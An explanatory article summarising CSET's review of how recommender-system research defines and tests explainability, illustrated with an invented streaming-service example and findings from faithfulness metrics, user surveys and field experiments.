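# How Explainability Claims Are Tested: CSET's "Putting Explainable AI to the Test"

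## What the report examined and what researchers mean by explainability

An AI system is explainable if its outputs come with reasons people can understand. A credit model, for instance, is explainable if rejected applicants also receive reasons they can follow. Researchers have worked on explainability since the expert systems of the 1980s, and newer kinds of model have made it harder to achieve. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) start with a simple linear model that predicts salary from age and years of schooling. The model has two main numbers, one to multiply each variable, and they show how much weight age carries. A deep neural network has millions or billions of numbers, tied to the inputs and to one another in complex ways. Engineers can look up every number and still not know why the network misclassified a cat as a dog.

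A US lender that refuses credit must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". On its *AI Research* page (2020), NIST, the US standards agency, wrote that AI "must be explainable to society". Such demands depend on someone being able to check whether a system is explainable, and it was unclear how anyone does this. *Putting Explainable AI to the Test*, a review by Mina Narayanan, Christian Schoeberl and Tim G. J. Rudner, addresses that question. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published it in February 2025.

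The three authors read research papers on recommendation systems, which are AI systems that select or rank items for a particular user. Suppose a streaming service scores every film for a subscriber, Ana, and puts the highest-scoring one, a heist comedy, at the top of her screen with the label "Because you like heist films". The system based 0.8 of the film's 0.9 score on the fact that subscribers with viewing histories like Ana's had watched it to the end, a technique engineers call collaborative filtering. The heist films in Ana's own history contributed only 0.1.

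CSET examined how researchers in this literature describe explainability and interpretability, and how they evaluate their claims to have achieved them. Recommendation systems suited this purpose because they often come with explanations. Studying the tests that AI developers run on their own products would have been more direct, but developers do not always publish data on those tests. CSET also read papers because developers may copy researchers' methods, though it left open how much they do. This account of the findings relies on CSET's executive summary and its one-page *Key Takeaways from "Putting Explainable AI to the Test"*.

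On evaluation, CSET identified five approaches and found that papers test whether a system meets its specification far more often than whether it works in the real world. The finding on descriptions comes before that one logically, since a test is only as good as the idea of what it tests. Researchers describe explainability and interpretability differently from paper to paper, and they do not clearly separate the two. ("Interpretability" is often just another word for explainability; some writers keep it for how far people can make sense of a model or its output.)

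### Four kinds of description

Narayanan, Schoeberl and Rudner sorted the descriptions of explainability into four kinds. Some papers describe it in terms of other principles, such as transparency. Some describe how engineers built the system. Some say that an explainable system gives a rationale for its recommendations, and some name an outcome that the explanations should bring about. Each kind calls for a different way of checking whether Ana's streaming service is telling the truth when it advertises an explainable recommender, even though the four can sound alike.

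If the service calls its recommender explainable because it is transparent, an evaluator must still decide what transparency requires. It might mean that Ana can find out which of her data the system used, or that an outside auditor can inspect the scoring code. "Transparency" is no clearer a term than "explainability". Rudner and Toner complained that people in the field use "transparency", "trustworthiness", "reliability" and "verifiability" loosely or interchangeably. If the chosen principle is trust instead, the evaluator might give Ana a questionnaire and never look at the code.

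Describing explainability by its technical implementation leads to different tests. *Model-agnostic vs. Model-intrinsic Interpretability for Explainable Product Search*, a paper from the neighbouring field of product search, compares two designs. In a model-intrinsic design, the explanation comes from the model's own workings, while a model-agnostic method works from outside the model and can be used with any model. If the streaming service has an intrinsic design, the evaluator can check that 0.8 and 0.1 add up to 0.9, then delete the heist films from Ana's history and see whether the score falls to 0.8. If the service has fitted a second, simpler model to imitate the first, the evaluator can count how often the two agree. The evaluator can run these checks on a computer overnight, without involving Ana. The explanation "Because you like heist films" does badly on them because it leaves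 out eight-ninths of the score.

The same line does well if explainability means giving a rationale. In *Visualization for Recommendation Explainability*, a survey of visual explanations, Chatti, Guesmi and Muslim (2023) write that explainable recommenders "provide a human-understandable rationale for their outputs". To test this, the evaluator would check that every recommended film comes with a reason and ask a few readers to restate the reason in their own words, which they could easily do for heist films. The description doesn't require the rationale to match what drove the score. A researcher who wants that has to add it as a separate requirement, usually called faithfulness.

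Finally, the service might say that its explanations are meant to help people pick films they will enjoy. To test this, Ana has to watch the film. If the explanation led her to expect an amusing heist and she got one, it worked, regardless of how the system calculated the recommendation.

Researchers also mix these kinds of description. In the sentence before the one quoted above, Chatti and colleagues call explanations a step towards "transparent and trustworthy recommender systems", so their abstract moves from principles to rationale within two sentences. This does no harm in the introduction to a survey, but an evaluator who used it to specify a test would have to choose which description to test against.

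### Seven aims, and how they conflict

Explanations can have many outcomes, so a description by outcome leaves open which one is meant, though it still looks like the most useful of the four for anyone who cares about users. Tintarev and Masthoff (2012), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, list seven aims that explanations can have. The right-hand column below applies each one to Ana.

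| Aim | Definition by Tintarev and Masthoff | A possible measure in Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Explain how the system works | Whether Ana can say what produced the score |
| Scrutability | Allow users to tell the system it is wrong | Whether Ana can reject "you like heist films" and see the list change |
| Trust | Increase users' confidence in the system | Ana's stated confidence in the service |
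| Effectiveness | Help users make good decisions | How much Ana's opinion of the film changes after watching it |
| Persuasiveness | Convince users to try or buy | Whether Ana presses play |
| Efficiency | Help users make decisions faster | Seconds until Ana chooses |
| Satisfaction | Increase the ease of use or enjoyment | Ana's rating of the explanation |

"Effectiveness" has a narrower meaning here than in CSET's phrase "system effectiveness", which covers whether a system operates as intended in the real world. A service that intends its explanations to sell films could pass a test of system effectiveness just by showing that they are persuasive.

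The aims can conflict. A line such as "Everyone is watching this" may persuade Ana to play a film she will dislike, so it does not help her choose well. Transparency can raise or lower trust, depending on what it reveals. Ana may think less of the service if she learns that it chose the film based on strangers' habits. Tintarev and Masthoff also give an example of an explanation that is effective without being transparent. "It is a funny comedy" can help a person choose even when the system picked the film by collaborative filtering and its humor played no part.

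They also measured one of the conflicts, between effectiveness and satisfaction, in four experiments with 33 to 48 participants each. Three experiments used films and one used cameras. Participants saw an item with a short explanation and rated how much they expected to like it, from 1 to 7. They then tried the item, or in the first three experiments read Amazon reviews of it instead, and rated it again. Effectiveness was measured as the average of |*r₁* − *r₂*|, where *r₁* is the first rating and *r₂* the second, so a smaller average means a more effective explanation. Taking the absolute value keeps opposite errors from cancelling out. Without it, an explanation that made one person overrate a camera by two points and another underrate it by two would have a perfect average of zero.

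For cameras, one group read explanations that gave the type, brand and price, while another read personalized explanations that gave the three features each participant had marked as most important. The personalized explanations were less effective, leaving people an average of 1.88 points from their later opinion, against 1.14 for the other group. But people liked them better, rating them 3.27 out of 7 against 2.38. Both differences were statistically significant. The personalized explanations also helped more people form an opinion, as only 1.6% of their readers' first ratings were "no opinion", against 16.7% for the other group. The first two film experiments showed differences in the same direction, although those in effectiveness could have been due to chance.

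In the last experiment, participants watched short films. A bare statement of whether the film was in the Internet Movie Database's top 50 short films now had the smallest gap, 1.09 points, compared with 1.78 for explanations that described the film's features without personalization and 1.69 for those with it. Yet people who read the bare statement declined to give a first rating 28.9% of the time, far more than the others, and they rated it as the worst explanation. Tintarev and Masthoff suspect the measure is flawed, because many of these readers gave a first rating at the middle of the scale, and a first rating of 4 can be wrong by at most 3 points, while a 7 can be wrong by 6. An explanation that tells people almost nothing can therefore score as the most helpful for deciding. Personalization also no longer pleased people more, probably because it named actors and directors they had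 never heard of.

The samples were small, all the participants were university staff and students, and the explanations were simple templates. I would not conclude from these experiments that personalization misleads people in general, and the researchers who ran them don't either.

 

They do show how much the choice of aim affects which explanation is chosen. Using the same camera data, a shop that wanted to please readers would have picked different explanations from one that wanted buyers to be well informed.

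### Whether the two terms need separating

CSET also observed that papers do not clearly separate explainability from interpretability. In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for NIST, Broniatowski (2021) argues that they should. The argument draws on experimental psychology, particularly a theory that people store information at several levels of precision at once and prefer to make decisions using the simplest level that still makes a meaningful distinction. On this view, an explanation describes the mechanism that led to an output, while an interpretation describes what the output means for a person's decision, given that person's goals and background knowledge.

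Broniatowski illustrates the distinction with a car's "check engine" light. The explanation is that the car's software detected irregularities in the fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should go to a mechanic. For Ana's film, the explanation would be the sum of 0.8 and 0.1, and the interpretation might be that this is a light film of the sort Ana usually finishes. An engineer debugging the recommender needs the sum, but Ana probably does not. Broniatowski's practical reason for separating the terms is that if a standard treats them as separate requirements, developers can design and measure each for the people who need it. Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems*, have since set out to develop psychometric evaluations of both.

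The difference between interpretability and explainability is real, but researchers who separate the terms disagree about what each one means. Zahra Atf and Peter R. Lewis, who also note that the literature often treats the terms as synonyms, use interpretability for analyzing a system's underlying reasoning and explainability for describing the factors that drove a decision. An engineer who traces how the network reached 0.9 is therefore seeking an explanation in Broniatowski's vocabulary but doing interpretability work in theirs. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Broniatowski quotes, distinguishes kinds of model instead. In her usage, an interpretable model has a restricted form that makes it useful or true to what experts know of the domain, while explainability involves building a second model afterwards to explain a black box. A rule that every recommender must be "interpretable"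 would mean something different under each definition. Asking researchers to observe the distinction would help little unless they also specified which distinction they meant.

One of the CSET review's authors had earlier co-written a brief that does not distinguish interpretability from explainability. Rudner and Toner open the 2021 brief with "Interpretability, also often referred to as explainability", and go on to use the first word for both. They also write that the field lacks a common, well-defined vocabulary, which makes progress hard to measure. Their use of one word for both is in some tension with that criticism, but it does not weaken the brief, because they say what interpretability should achieve. Human operators should be able to make sure that a system works as intended, and get an explanation when it behaves unexpectedly. Rudner and Toner can then judge a method against that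 purpose. For example, saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a model's classification, show that a model recognized a sailboat partly by the sea around it, but they do not help an observer understand what might have led to a different outcome.

The term "explainable" causes problems when people use it without saying what the explanations are for. A lender might buy a credit model because a paper calls it explainable, when the researchers tested only whether applicants found the model's reasons clear. US credit rules require the reasons to be accurate. The lender could send letters that every applicant understands and still break the rules, because nobody had checked the reasons against the factors the model scored. The policy paper *Explainable AI Policy* likewise concludes that the cluster of related terms frustrates and confuses policy initiatives.

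Researchers can mislead themselves in the same way. Tintarev and Masthoff found several studies that seemed to test whether explanations help people decide well but tested something else. One team calculated how often a recommender's first suggestion was acceptable, which measures speed more than the quality of the choice. Another checked how well the features named in an explanation covered the features in the user's profile. This measures the profile, so a user could score highly and still choose a book not worth reading.

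The variation in descriptions is therefore a more serious problem than the blurring of the two terms. Researchers can call the property explainability, interpretability, or both, if they state what the explanations should do, for whom, and how they measured it. Without those statements, readers have little to check, even if a paper distinguishes carefully between the terms. The blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* attributes many of the field's disappointments to this omission. It argues that researchers never did well at establishing "what an explanation is supposed to do", so techniques became popular and critics then found their blind spots.

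CSET cautions that its results may not carry over to research on other kinds of AI. The findings on vocabulary probably do, since Broniatowski, Atf and Lewis all describe the same interchangeable use of terms without confining it to recommenders. The aims of explanation may vary more in recommendation than elsewhere. A streaming service has a commercial reason to persuade Ana, but there should be no such reason to persuade a radiologist who uses a tool to read scans, so researchers in medicine might agree more closely on what an explanation is for.

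## Five ways researchers test an explainability claim

CSET sorts tests of explainability by purpose. In an evaluation of system correctness, researchers check whether they built the system to their own specifications. In an evaluation of system effectiveness, they check whether it works as intended in the real world.

Passing a "correctness" test means less than the word suggests, because the researchers write the specification. Ana's label, "Because you like heist films", passes if the specification requires only a genre she has watched, but fails if it requires whatever contributed most to the score. The service can't learn from either result whether Ana ends up with a film she enjoys.

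CSET holds that researchers need both kinds of test. Ana can report that a label is clear, but an engineer has to check whether it is true, and that check won't show whether anybody reads it. Sokol and Vogt (2024) make a similar point in *A Case for Compositional and Contextual Validation of XAI Building Blocks*. They call user studies invaluable for judging how an explanation comes across in a particular setting, but want its technical components validated separately.

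CSET's five approaches divide roughly between the two.

| Approach | What researchers do | What they mainly test | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case study | Show the explanations for a few examples | Correctness | 88% |
| Comparative evaluation | Score the system against alternatives | Correctness | 63% |
| Parameter tuning | Change a setting and record how the scores move | Correctness | No figure |
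| Survey | Ask people about the explanations | Effectiveness | 19% |
| Operational evaluation | Put the system into use and record what happens | Effectiveness | 4% |

The shares come from Werner (2025), *Report Finds Gaps in AI Explainability Testing, Calls for Stronger Evaluation Standards*, on the news page of BABL AI, an AI auditing firm. Even without parameter tuning, they add up to 174%, because a paper counts once for every approach it used. At least 51% of the papers used both a case study and a comparative evaluation (88 + 63 − 100). Between 19% and 23% used a survey, an operational evaluation or both, depending on how many papers used both, so roughly four in five used neither.

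Ana's service can try all five approaches. Every number about the service below is invented.

### Case studies

In a case study, researchers pick a few recommendations and show them with their explanations. The service might print Ana's screen, with the heist comedy and its label, next to the four heist films in her history. Readers can see what an explanation looks like and judge whether it seems sensible. A case study takes an afternoon, which probably helps explain the 88%.

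But readers do not know how the researchers chose Ana. Suppose the labels fit the subscriber's history in 60% of all recommendations, and the researchers print three examples. Three random draws would all fit only about 22% of the time (0.6³), but researchers who hand-pick their examples can get three good ones every time. Random selection would prevent this, but it would not help readers detect the problem with Ana's label, which looks as sensible as one that gave the real cause.

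Montagna, De Biasio and colleagues (2023), in *Graph-based Explainable Recommendation Systems*, found much the same reliance on examples in a review of one family of recommenders. These systems link users, films, directors and so on in a network, and can explain a recommendation with a path through it: the user watched *Forrest Gump*, Robert Zemeckis directed it, and Zemeckis also directed *Back to the Future*. All the studies in the review measured recommendation quality with standard metrics, but only six of the 27 works the team classified measured the quality of the explanations. Typically, researchers drew one path for one user and remarked that it seemed realistic. The review is a position paper that argues for more measurement. The team started from different surveys than CSET did, although some of the 27 works may also be in CSET's sample.

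### A faithfulness calculation

Researchers who want more than examples need a numerical score for each explanation. To test faithfulness, they can remove the part of the user's history that the explanation cites and measure how the recommendation changes. Barkan, Schein and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration*, give the example of a user who was recommended *The Lion King*. When they hid the films their method had identified as responsible, *The Lion King* fell far down the user's list.

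Ana has watched 40 films, four of them heist films. The evaluator deletes those four from her history, leaves the model as it is, and asks it for a new score. The heist comedy falls from 0.9 to 0.8. One of the measures that Barkan and colleagues use divides the new score by the old one:

0.8 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.89

A lower result means a more faithful explanation. Here 89% of the score survives without the films that supposedly explain it. (The example assumes that the other 0.8 stays put. In a real recommender, deleting four films could also change which subscribers count as similar to Ana, so the two parts would not come apart so neatly.)

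An 11% drop is hard to interpret without a comparison. *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025) uses a control in which removing an item that the explanation mentions should change the prediction more than removing one it does not. The evaluator restores the heist films and deletes four comedies that many of the subscribers similar to Ana had also watched. The score falls to 0.65, a drop two and a half times as large as the one from removing the heist films, so the label fails the test.

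The evaluator can also look at rank, since Ana sees a list of films, not their scores. In *Counterfactually Evaluating Explanations in Recommender Systems*, Yao, Wang and Li (2022) remove the cited films from the training data, retrain the model, and subtract the recommended film's new score from the highest new score among the other films. A positive result means that the recommendation would have changed. If retraining also puts the heist comedy at 0.80, and the runner-up scores 0.77, the result is −0.03, so the comedy would have topped Ana's list even if she had never watched a heist film. If the runner-up had scored 0.84, the result would have been +0.04 and the label would have passed, even though the heist films contributed exactly as much as before. A test based on rank therefore depends partly on how close the other films' scores are.

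Retraining is slow, so Yao and colleagues also tried a shortcut that updates only part of the model. Barkan and colleagues hide films from the existing model without retraining it. Hiding films shows what the existing model relies on, while retraining shows what the service would have recommended if it had never had the data.

Barkan and colleagues compared their method with nine others on MovieLens, a standard set of real film ratings. With a common type of recommender called matrix factorization, they removed the three films that their method ranked as most responsible for a recommendation. On average, about 96% of the score remained, and the recommended film stayed in the top five 94% of the time. None of the nine other methods did better. Users in this dataset have on average about 95 films in their histories, so any three may contribute little to a recommendation. With a different recommender,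 a variational autoencoder, the same procedure left 74% of the score. Even the most faithful of ten explainers can thus leave nearly all of a score unexplained, and Ana's label, at 89%, would compare reasonably well with the matrix factorization result.

### Comparative evaluations

Once each explanation has a score, researchers can compare explainers. The service runs its new explainer on 1,000 subscribers and finds that 85% of the score remains after it removes the three cited films, against 97% after it removes three films at random. The new explainer does better than the random baseline, but an engineer then adds a rival that searches each history for the three most influential films, and removing those leaves only 70%. A paper that reported only the random baseline would make the new explainer look much better than one that included the rival.

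Comparing explainers takes fairly little computing and involves no users, but making the comparison fair is difficult. In *From Top-1 to Top-K*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) re-tested eleven explainers with a common set of tests. These explainers find changes to a user's history that would alter the recommendation. The original papers had used different datasets, recommenders, metrics and even forms of explanation, so readers could not directly compare their results. Some earlier claims held up. For example, an explainer called LXR again did best in most tests of how well a method ranks the films in a history by importance.

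When the methods had to produce a definite set of films to remove, none was best on every measure. On MovieLens, with matrix factorization, LXR pushed the recommended film out of the top three in 81% of cases, but removed about 11 films. ACCENT removed a single film and succeeded 18% of the time. Researchers who care about effect would choose LXR, and those who want a short explanation might choose ACCENT. A third method, PRINCE, removed about 10 films and succeeded only 14% of the time, so longer explanations were not always more effective.

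A comparison can also measure the wrong thing. When systems write their explanations as sentences, researchers often score them by how closely they resemble users' reviews. *FIRE* (2025) objects that such scores can penalize a valid paraphrase. A more basic objection is that a review records why a viewer liked a film, which may have nothing to do with why the system picked it. "Subscribers with histories like yours finished this film" accurately describes most of Ana's recommendation, but it would score badly because nobody writes that in a review. Of the six works in Montagna and colleagues' literature review that measured explanations, three relied on matching them to users' reviews.

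### Parameter tuning

Parameter tuning means changing a setting of the system and recording how the results change. Ana's service varies the number of films that an explanation may cite. When the cited films are removed, 96% of the score remains with one film, 88% with three, 84% with five and 82% with ten. The engineers choose five because citing ten lowers the remaining score by only two more points. They learn how sensitive the explainer is to the setting and when citing more films adds little. This helps them build the explainer, but it doesn't test whether Ana wants to read five titles.

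Barkan and colleagues ran a test of this kind. Their method compares a user's history with those of other users, tracks how the score changes from one history to the other, and credits each film with its share of the change. They varied how many other histories the method samples, and the gains levelled off at about ten.

Researchers risk tuning a system to a metric and then presenting the same metric as proof. Suppose the service tries 20 settings that are equally good, and that chance moves each result by about two percentage points (one standard deviation). The best of the 20 will look nearly four points better than average through luck alone. Researchers guard against this by tuning on one group of users and reporting results on another, as Barkan and colleagues did. Their method also produces several candidate explanations for each recommendation and keeps the one with the highest faithfulness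 score. That is a legitimate way to look for faithful explanations, but it partly builds in a good result on the metric used for the selection, even when the results come from a separate group of users. Barkan and colleagues report several metrics, which helps, though all of them work by removing or keeping items in the history.

Berlin (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Defaults in Recommender System Evaluation*, warns of hidden configuration behavior in the software researchers use and asks them to report more openly how they tune.

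### Surveys

Researchers can reasonably start with tests run on a computer. AIhub's *Are Model Explanations Useful in Practice?* (2023) recommends using cheaper, noisier tests to narrow down the candidates before running a study with real users. Most of the papers in CSET's sample stop before the user study. Yao and colleagues give the usual reasons: studies with people are slow and expensive, and the answers carry human biases. Recruiting a new panel for every change is also impractical for an engineer who changes the explainer every week.

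Ana's service does pay for a survey, in which 500 subscribers rate from 1 to 5 how well they understand why they got a film. "Because you like heist films" averages 4.2, and "Subscribers with histories like yours finished this film" averages 3.1. The service keeps the heist explanation, which accounts for a ninth of the film's score, and drops the one that accounts for the other eight-ninths. The subscribers answer honestly, but they have no way to know which explanation is true.

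Something like this seems to have happened in a real survey. Yao and colleagues recruited 400 people online and kept the answers of 384. Participants imagined that they had watched nine given films, saw a recommendation with three of the nine as its explanation, and rated the explanation on seven questions. The transparency question was whether the explanation helped them understand how the system works. Ratings on that question correlated more strongly with the overlap in genre between the cited films and the recommended one (0.46) than with the effect of removing the cited films (0.37). The recommender used matrix factorization, which learns from ratings and is given no genre information. The survey contained only 12 explanations, so the gap between the two correlations could easily be chance. The written comments are better evidence, because several people who gave high marks said that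 the genres matched and that this made sense to them.

*Tell Me the Good Stuff* (2025) reports a survey of 129 people that compared purely positive explanations of film recommendations with ones that also mentioned drawbacks. People rated the positive ones higher for satisfaction, trust, effectiveness and transparency. But the explanations described only the films' features, so the positive version probably didn't reveal more about how a recommender works. People may have liked it better, and that may have influenced their other answers. The paper acknowledges that the placement of the negative information may also have affected the ratings.

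The design of a survey can bias the answers too. *From latent factors to language* (2025) points out that asking participants to compare explanations implies that some must be better than others. People can also misjudge their own understanding. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), participants rated their understanding lower after attempting a set of tasks.

### Operational evaluations

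In an operational evaluation, researchers put the system to use and record what people do. For a month, Ana's service shows explanations to half of its subscribers and none to the other half. Visits end with someone pressing play 50% of the time without explanations and 51% of the time with them. This comparison shows that explanations changed behavior, which none of the service's other tests could establish.

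Netflix ran such a test for five weeks on its mobile app with tens of millions of members, some of whom saw no explanations (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*). Each explanation was a sentence that likened the recommended title to one the member already knew. The explanations shifted viewing by 0.2% towards titles that members had not watched before, and the number of sessions in which a member found something to play rose by 0.3%. Both differences were statistically significant.

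Effects this small show why so few papers include an operational evaluation. If half of all sessions originally ended in a play (an invented figure), a relative rise of 0.3% would bring the share to 50.15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 1.7 million independent sessions in each group. University teams rarely have a service that large to experiment on.

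Netflix also tested correctness. Before a member saw an explanation, a language model checked it against three required criteria, and the system rewrote or dropped those that failed. People reviewed a sample of about 300 explanations every week and kept finding some that met every criterion but were still confusing or oddly framed. Kong and colleagues call such quality checks necessary but not sufficient, and ran the experiment to find out whether explanations helped members.

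Kong and colleagues found that members watched a little more widely and gave up a little less often, but the experiment did not measure what members understood. It also could not show whether the reasons were faithful. A language model wrote the explanations for each title, and a separate model chose which one a member would see, so members could have responded to an appealing sentence regardless of why the title was recommended. The test covered only the mobile app and one type of explanation, and the researchers do not know whether the gains would carry over elsewhere. Ana's service would have the same uncertainty if it ran its month-long test only on new subscribers, who have short histories and may be more willing to take a suggestion.

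### Why the approach does not settle the question

Matching each approach to correctness or effectiveness is a rule of thumb, with exceptions in both directions. Tintarev and Masthoff's camera experiment was a comparative evaluation, but it measured how well each style of explanation prepared people for the camera itself, which bears directly on effectiveness. Yao and colleagues ran a survey, but mainly to find out whether a formula could substitute for human ratings. One team in Montagna and colleagues' review had ten people rate the explanations for 100 recommendations. All ten had experience in machine learning, so their ratings are weak evidence of how an ordinary viewer would fare.

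The 19% to 23% figure is therefore not the share of papers that showed explanations working for people. That share would be lower if some of the surveys behind the figure measured only whether people liked what they read, and higher if CSET counted some experiments with users only as comparative evaluations. To classify a paper, a reader has to look at what the researchers measured and on whom.

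## Whether passing a technical test shows that an explanation helps people

Roughly four in five of the papers in CSET's sample used neither a survey nor an operational evaluation. That would do little harm if technical tests predicted whether an explanation helps people. Researchers have since tested parts of that assumption directly.

### Counting the tests with people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, looked beyond recommenders to explainable AI as a whole. With a librarian's help they searched Scopus, a database of research papers, and found 18,254 with a term such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract. In 253 of them, the title or abstract also had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". The team read those 253, set 16 aside as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had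 tested their method on people. (A news page from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, gives 126.)

The same 128 papers produce two very different shares:

128 ÷ 18,254 ≈ 0.7%

128 ÷ 237 ≈ 54%

The 0.7% is probably much too low as an estimate of how often researchers test with people. The calculation counts the other 18,001 papers as untested, though nobody read them. To match the search, an abstract needed "human" or "user" just before a word from a short list that included "experiment", "evaluation" and "interview". "Study" was not on the list. An abstract that mentioned only a "user study", or said only "we recruited 40 participants", would not match.

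Suh and colleagues answer that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. But they also cite Nauta and colleagues' review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five had tested with users, nearly 30 times the 0.7% figure. Some of the gap may come from papers in which scientists use an explanation tool to make discoveries in their own data, with no other user in mind, though Suh and colleagues expect such papers to be a small minority.

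The 54% has the opposite problem, because it covers only papers whose abstracts used the language of human evaluation. Surprisingly, 109 of those papers still had no human evaluation. Some described their method as explainable by design and so not in need of one. Others compared the system's output with labels that people had written earlier.

Neither figure is comparable with CSET's 19% to 23%, because both depend on how researchers worded their abstracts. Nauta and colleagues' figure of one in five is a better comparison, and it is close to CSET's result.

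Even the 128 papers that involved people vary in quality. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. In many, participants only said whether they found the method explainable, yes or no, or whether they preferred it to an alternative with grammatical errors or faulty logic.

Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues (2024), in *Whom do Explanations Serve?*, searched six databases for papers from 2017 to 2022 on explanations in recommender systems. They kept only those that had tested the explanations on users and checked the results for statistical significance, which left 124 papers containing 158 user studies. One branch of the field produced nearly as many qualifying papers in six years as Suh and colleagues counted for the whole field in a decade, and under a stricter condition. The two sets may barely overlap, because a paper that uses only the term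 "explainable recommendation" would not have matched Suh and colleagues' search.

The 124 papers are consistent with CSET's low shares, because Wardatzky and colleagues did not count the papers without user studies. If the whole literature were 620 papers, for example, 124 would be a fifth of it. So even a low share can amount to a substantial body of evidence. Wardatzky and colleagues also searched for "justification", "intelligible" and "transparent" as well as "explainable" and "interpretable". If researchers who run user studies tend to prefer the first three terms, CSET's sample, which was built around explainability and interpretability, would contain too few of their papers.

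The participants in the 158 studies came mostly from particular groups, which may not represent the people who use such recommenders. Researchers often recruit through crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Wardatzky and colleagues cite evidence that Mechanical Turk workers are younger and better paid than the average for their country. The choice of participants matters because, in several experiments they review, how well a persuasive explanation worked depended on the reader's personality. Papers also described their participants inconsistently, which makes the results harder to reproduce.

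Some studies also measured something easier to test than the property they named. Studies of scrutability, meaning whether users can tell the system it is wrong, measured how much control users felt they had. A user could feel fully in control even if her corrections never change what the system shows her.

### Explanations of known correctness

To find out whether researchers need user studies, someone has to vary how correct an explanation is and measure how that affects the people who read it. Counting user studies cannot show this. Earlier researchers had compared existing explanation methods on images and found no clear link between a method's technical scores and how well people predicted the model's output. But the methods also differed in appearance and complexity, and people can often recognize what is in a picture without any explanation.

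In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed both problems by using an artificial task. They generated wavy curves of 200 points and hid one decisive feature, 30 points wide, at a random place in each. A peak there meant Class A and a valley meant Class B. The rest of the curve had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people could not pick out the decisive one by eye. A coloured band, made to look like the output of a common explanation method, marked the part of the curve that supposedly drove the AI's decision. The decisions actually came from the peak-or-valley rule, not an AI, so the researchers knew exactly what a correct explanation was.

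The researchers recruited 200 people online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and split them into four groups. One group saw the band in the right place. For the other three, the researchers slid the band sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the decisive feature, and changed nothing else about it. Each person practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's answer after each, and then predicted its answer for 20 more without feedback, a task called forward simulation. Guessing would get half of the answers right.

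| Correctness of the explanation | Participants | Average share of correct predictions | Participants who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

People did clearly worse with explanations that were 70% correct than with fully correct ones, by 14.6 percentage points. The drop from 85% to 70% correctness accounted for 8.1 of those points, and at 70% people did barely better than guessing.

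The other steps are less clear. Baer and colleagues wanted to be able to rule out a loss of ten percentage points, or two more errors in 20. Between 100% and 85% correctness, they could neither establish a loss nor rule out one that large, because the data fit anything from a drop of about 15 points to a gain of about 2. Between 70% and 55%, they found no loss and could rule out one of ten points. They conclude that not every difference in correctness changes understanding, and suggest a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%.

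That conclusion holds for the step from 70% to 55%, but possibly only because the 70% group was already within five points of guessing. A further fall of ten points would have put people well below chance, and making a nearly useless explanation worse could hardly do that much damage. The comparison at the top of the scale, which matters most to someone choosing between two good explainers, remains open.

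The results for fully correct explanations are a bigger problem for technical tests, because these explanations would get a perfect technical score, yet 28 of the 51 people who had them correctly predicted less than 80% of the answers. Many of those 28 stayed near 50%. Of the 23 people who did reach 80%, 11 could not name the rule. Some may have learned to use the band without understanding what it marked, or may have struggled to describe a shape in words.

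In a forward simulation, Ana would read labels for a while and then predict which film the service will put first. If she believed "Because you like heist films", she would expect the next heist film to come first, and would often be wrong, because the habits of similar subscribers count for eight times as much. The test would show that she misunderstands the recommender, but not whether she enjoys the film.

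The engineers at Ana's service also can't look up its label in the table, because nobody knows how to convert their scale to the one used there. They removed films and found that 89% of the score remained, whereas Baer and colleagues measured how much of a band lay in the right place. The experiment also tested one kind of explanation on abstract curves. People who know something about the subject might cope better with imperfect explanations, or be misled more easily.

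### Satisfied with an empty explanation

Baer and colleagues also asked participants whether they understood how the AI worked, which is an obvious alternative if technical scores are unreliable. In the group with 55% correct explanations, 37% agreed that they did, although the group as a whole performed close to the level of guessing. With fully correct explanations, 59% agreed. People's ratings had a weak to moderate correlation with their actual accuracy when the explanations were fully correct, and mostly almost none when they were not. In practice, users do not know whether the explanations they see are fully correct.

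Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested whether ratings can separate useful explanations from empty ones. They asked 189 people to choose the age at which someone should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension, to get the most money over a lifetime. One group of 63 practised without explanations. Another received useful explanations after each answer, such as that a person with a long lifespan should file late to get higher monthly payments. The third group received empty ones that only restated the answer, such as that filing at 70 produces the most benefits for this person. Everyone then took a test without help.

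People who had read useful explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 2.87 for those with no explanations and 3.05 for those with empty ones, so empty explanations were no better than none. The error with useful explanations was significantly smaller than with empty ones (p = 0.0025), but not significantly smaller than with none (p = 0.073). The group with useful explanations still earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy than either of the others.

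Yet the two groups that received explanations rated their satisfaction with the AI agent within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale. The researchers would have concluded that the empty explanations were as good as the useful ones if they had relied on that rating. Shymanski and colleagues cite an earlier study by Eiband and colleagues, in which empty explanations from a healthy-eating recommender raised users' trust as much as real ones.

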